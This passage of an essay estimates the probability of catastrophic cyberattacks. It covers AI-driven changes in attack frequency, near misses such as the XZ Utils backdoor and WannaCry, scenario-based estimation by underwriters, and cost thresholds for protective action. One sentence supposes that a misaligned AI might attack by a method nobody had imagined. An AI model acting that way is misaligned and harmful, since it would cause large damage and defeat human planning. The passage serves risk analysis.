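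Smaller attacks can test these forecasts sooner. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) suggests reviewing a model if it predicts a tenfold rise in damage and losses don't rise. If AI had made attacks of every size ten times as frequent, we would expect about seven attacks costing more than $1 billion in those eight months, compared with fewer than one without the rise. Of the year's best-known attacks, only the Binance theft is known to have cost that much. The chance of seeing at most one such attack is about 1% with a tenfold rise and 86% without it. Some costs may not be known yet, but this is good evidence against a tenfold rise in attacks of every size.

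It is much weaker evidence against a change that affects only the largest attacks. If AI lowered the tail exponent from 1 to 0.6, there would still be one attack a year above $1 billion. Attacks above $10 billion would come every four years instead of every ten, a change nobody could detect in eight months. The yearly chance of an attack above $100 billion would rise from 1% to 6%.

Evidence about attackers' abilities could reveal such a change sooner. Halstead and Righetti think most attackers are held back by a lack of elite exploits, so the clearest signs would be lone hackers using such exploits and a collapse in the prices brokers pay for them. Another sign would be a freely downloadable model that could write them. The 2026 tests already justify taking the possibility of a change seriously, but they show what AI can do when experts use it, and developers still restrict the strongest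 hacking functions.

### What do failed warnings and near misses add?

Failed warnings are evidence about how reliable the people who gave them are. Suppose officials warn of disaster in 90% of dangerous years and 80% of safe ones. Someone who thinks there is a 10% chance that this year is dangerous should then raise that estimate only to about 11% after hearing a warning. The long record of vague warnings is a good reason to give little weight to another one. But it isn't additional evidence that attacks are unlikely, because the warnings failed in the same quiet years that were already counted in estimating how likely attacks are. It also doesn't weaken test results that other people can check.

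Near misses count in favor of these forecasts. In March 2024 Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, noticed that logins to a test machine were taking about half a second too long. He traced the delay to XZ Utils, a compression library included in most versions of Linux. Someone using the name Jia Tan had spent more than two years winning the trust of its volunteer maintainer, then added a backdoor that would have let its owner run commands on affected servers. When Freund found the backdoor, it had reached only a few versions of Linux, mostly experimental ones.

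The backdoor could have given one attacker access to a huge number of servers, and Freund found it partly by luck. But nobody knows what Jia Tan wanted, and a spy would have had good reason to use the access sparingly. The world narrowly avoided a massive break-in, but that break-in may not have led to a catastrophe.

WannaCry came closer to causing mass damage, but even without its kill switch, it would have needed far more unpatched machines to reach $100 billion. Maersk's recovery would have been much worse without its surviving server in Ghana, but losing that server would not have increased NotPetya's worldwide damage tenfold.

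Forecasters can use near misses by estimating how often each would have become a catastrophe if events had gone slightly differently. With invented chances of 10% for WannaCry, 5% for NotPetya and 2% for XZ Utils, the expected number of catastrophes in 35 years is 0.17, or a chance of about 0.5% a year. This method uses evidence that forecasters ignore if they count only actual catastrophes. However, people remember dramatic escapes and can easily exaggerate how close a disaster came.

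The choice of reference class, the past events treated as comparable, matters as much. Johansmeyer's 22 events above $1 billion in 27 years, combined with an exponent of 0.74, imply a 2.7% yearly risk of a $100 billion event. Counting only the two large worms since 2009 gives about 0.4%. For power grids, Johansmeyer compares past blackouts and finds it highly improbable that a cyberattack would cut power to tens of millions of people. Those blackouts are useful for judging recovery, but few involved an attacker trying to prevent recovery.

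### Estimating attacks that have only been imagined

*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to estimate risks with no precedent. It divides possible disasters into those that have happened, those that people have imagined, and those that nobody has thought of. An analyst who uses only past events ignores the last two groups. This is the "Lucretius problem", assuming that the worst event so far is the worst possible.

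Carpenter and colleagues base their proposal on an exercise that the US Treasury runs for terrorism insurance, in which insurers estimate their losses from specific attacks. One scenario is a car bomb at a particular street corner in Atlanta, with 100 pounds of TNT and a stated quantity of radioactive caesium. Under the proposal, one group would write equally specific scenarios about AI. A separate group of underwriters, who assess risks for insurers, would estimate each scenario's yearly frequency and damage. The results would add up to a total expected loss, and the groups would then repeat the process with new scenarios.

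Suppose underwriters estimate that a $100 billion attack has a 0.5% chance of happening each year, which makes its expected loss $500 million a year. If an analyst who relies on past events has only a 20% chance of considering that attack, the analyst's estimate of yearly losses will be $400 million too low on average.

The separation is meant to prevent what Carpenter and colleagues call "hyperanxiety", in which a frightening story leads people to overestimate its probability and perhaps ban a technology without good reason. Writers can then invent extreme events, and underwriters can still call them nearly impossible. This would improve on many cyberattack scenarios, in which the same people choose both the story and the damage.

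The method's weak point is its reliance on underwriters' probability estimates. The mathematical case for it assumes these are right on average, which nobody can check for unprecedented attacks. The Treasury exercise is mainly about losses, so it doesn't show that insurers can estimate the probabilities. Carpenter and colleagues also acknowledge that real attacks may come in clusters, that attackers could learn from published scenarios, and that a misaligned AI might choose a method nobody had imagined.

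Years without a catastrophe can test the combined probability of many scenarios, even when they can't test any single one. If underwriters gave each of 20 separate scenarios a 0.5% yearly chance, the chance of at least one would be 9.5% a year. If all 20 had been possible since 1991, the chance of going 35 years without a catastrophe would have been only 3%. The underwriters would then have to lower some estimates, find scenarios that overlap, or explain which attacks have only recently become possible.

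### When is a small probability enough to act on?

A protective measure is worth its cost if it prevents a larger amount of expected damage. If a $100 billion attack has a 1% chance of happening each year, a measure that reduces that chance by a quarter prevents $250 million in expected damage a year. At 0.1% it prevents $25 million, and at 5% it prevents $1.25 billion. A measure that costs $100 million a year is worthwhile at 1% and 5% but not at 0.1%. Better backups and faster patching are easier to justify because they also reduce the damage from ordinary attacks.

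Other industries act on tiny probabilities without waiting for a disaster. Murray and colleagues cite the American aviation rule that failures that would prevent a safe landing must happen less than once in a billion flight hours. Aircraft makers can support this figure with data on individual parts. AI developers have much less data, so a similar limit for cyberattacks would be harder to enforce.

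An emergency response needs a different calculation, because acting on a false alarm also does harm. If a false alarm costs F and failing to respond to a real attack costs M, responding is worthwhile when the probability that the attack is real exceeds F/(F + M). If disconnecting important networks for a day costs $5 billion and would prevent $100 billion in damage, the threshold is about 5%. A mistaken military strike on the suspected attacker could start a war. If that would cost $1 trillion, and a justified strike would prevent $100 billion in damage, the threshold is about 91%.

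Warnings of rare events are also often false. If a system detects every catastrophic attack but also gives a false alarm in 5% of years without one, and the true risk is 1% a year, only about 17% of its alarms are real. A 17% chance of an attack is high enough to justify disconnecting the networks for a day but far too low to justify the strike.
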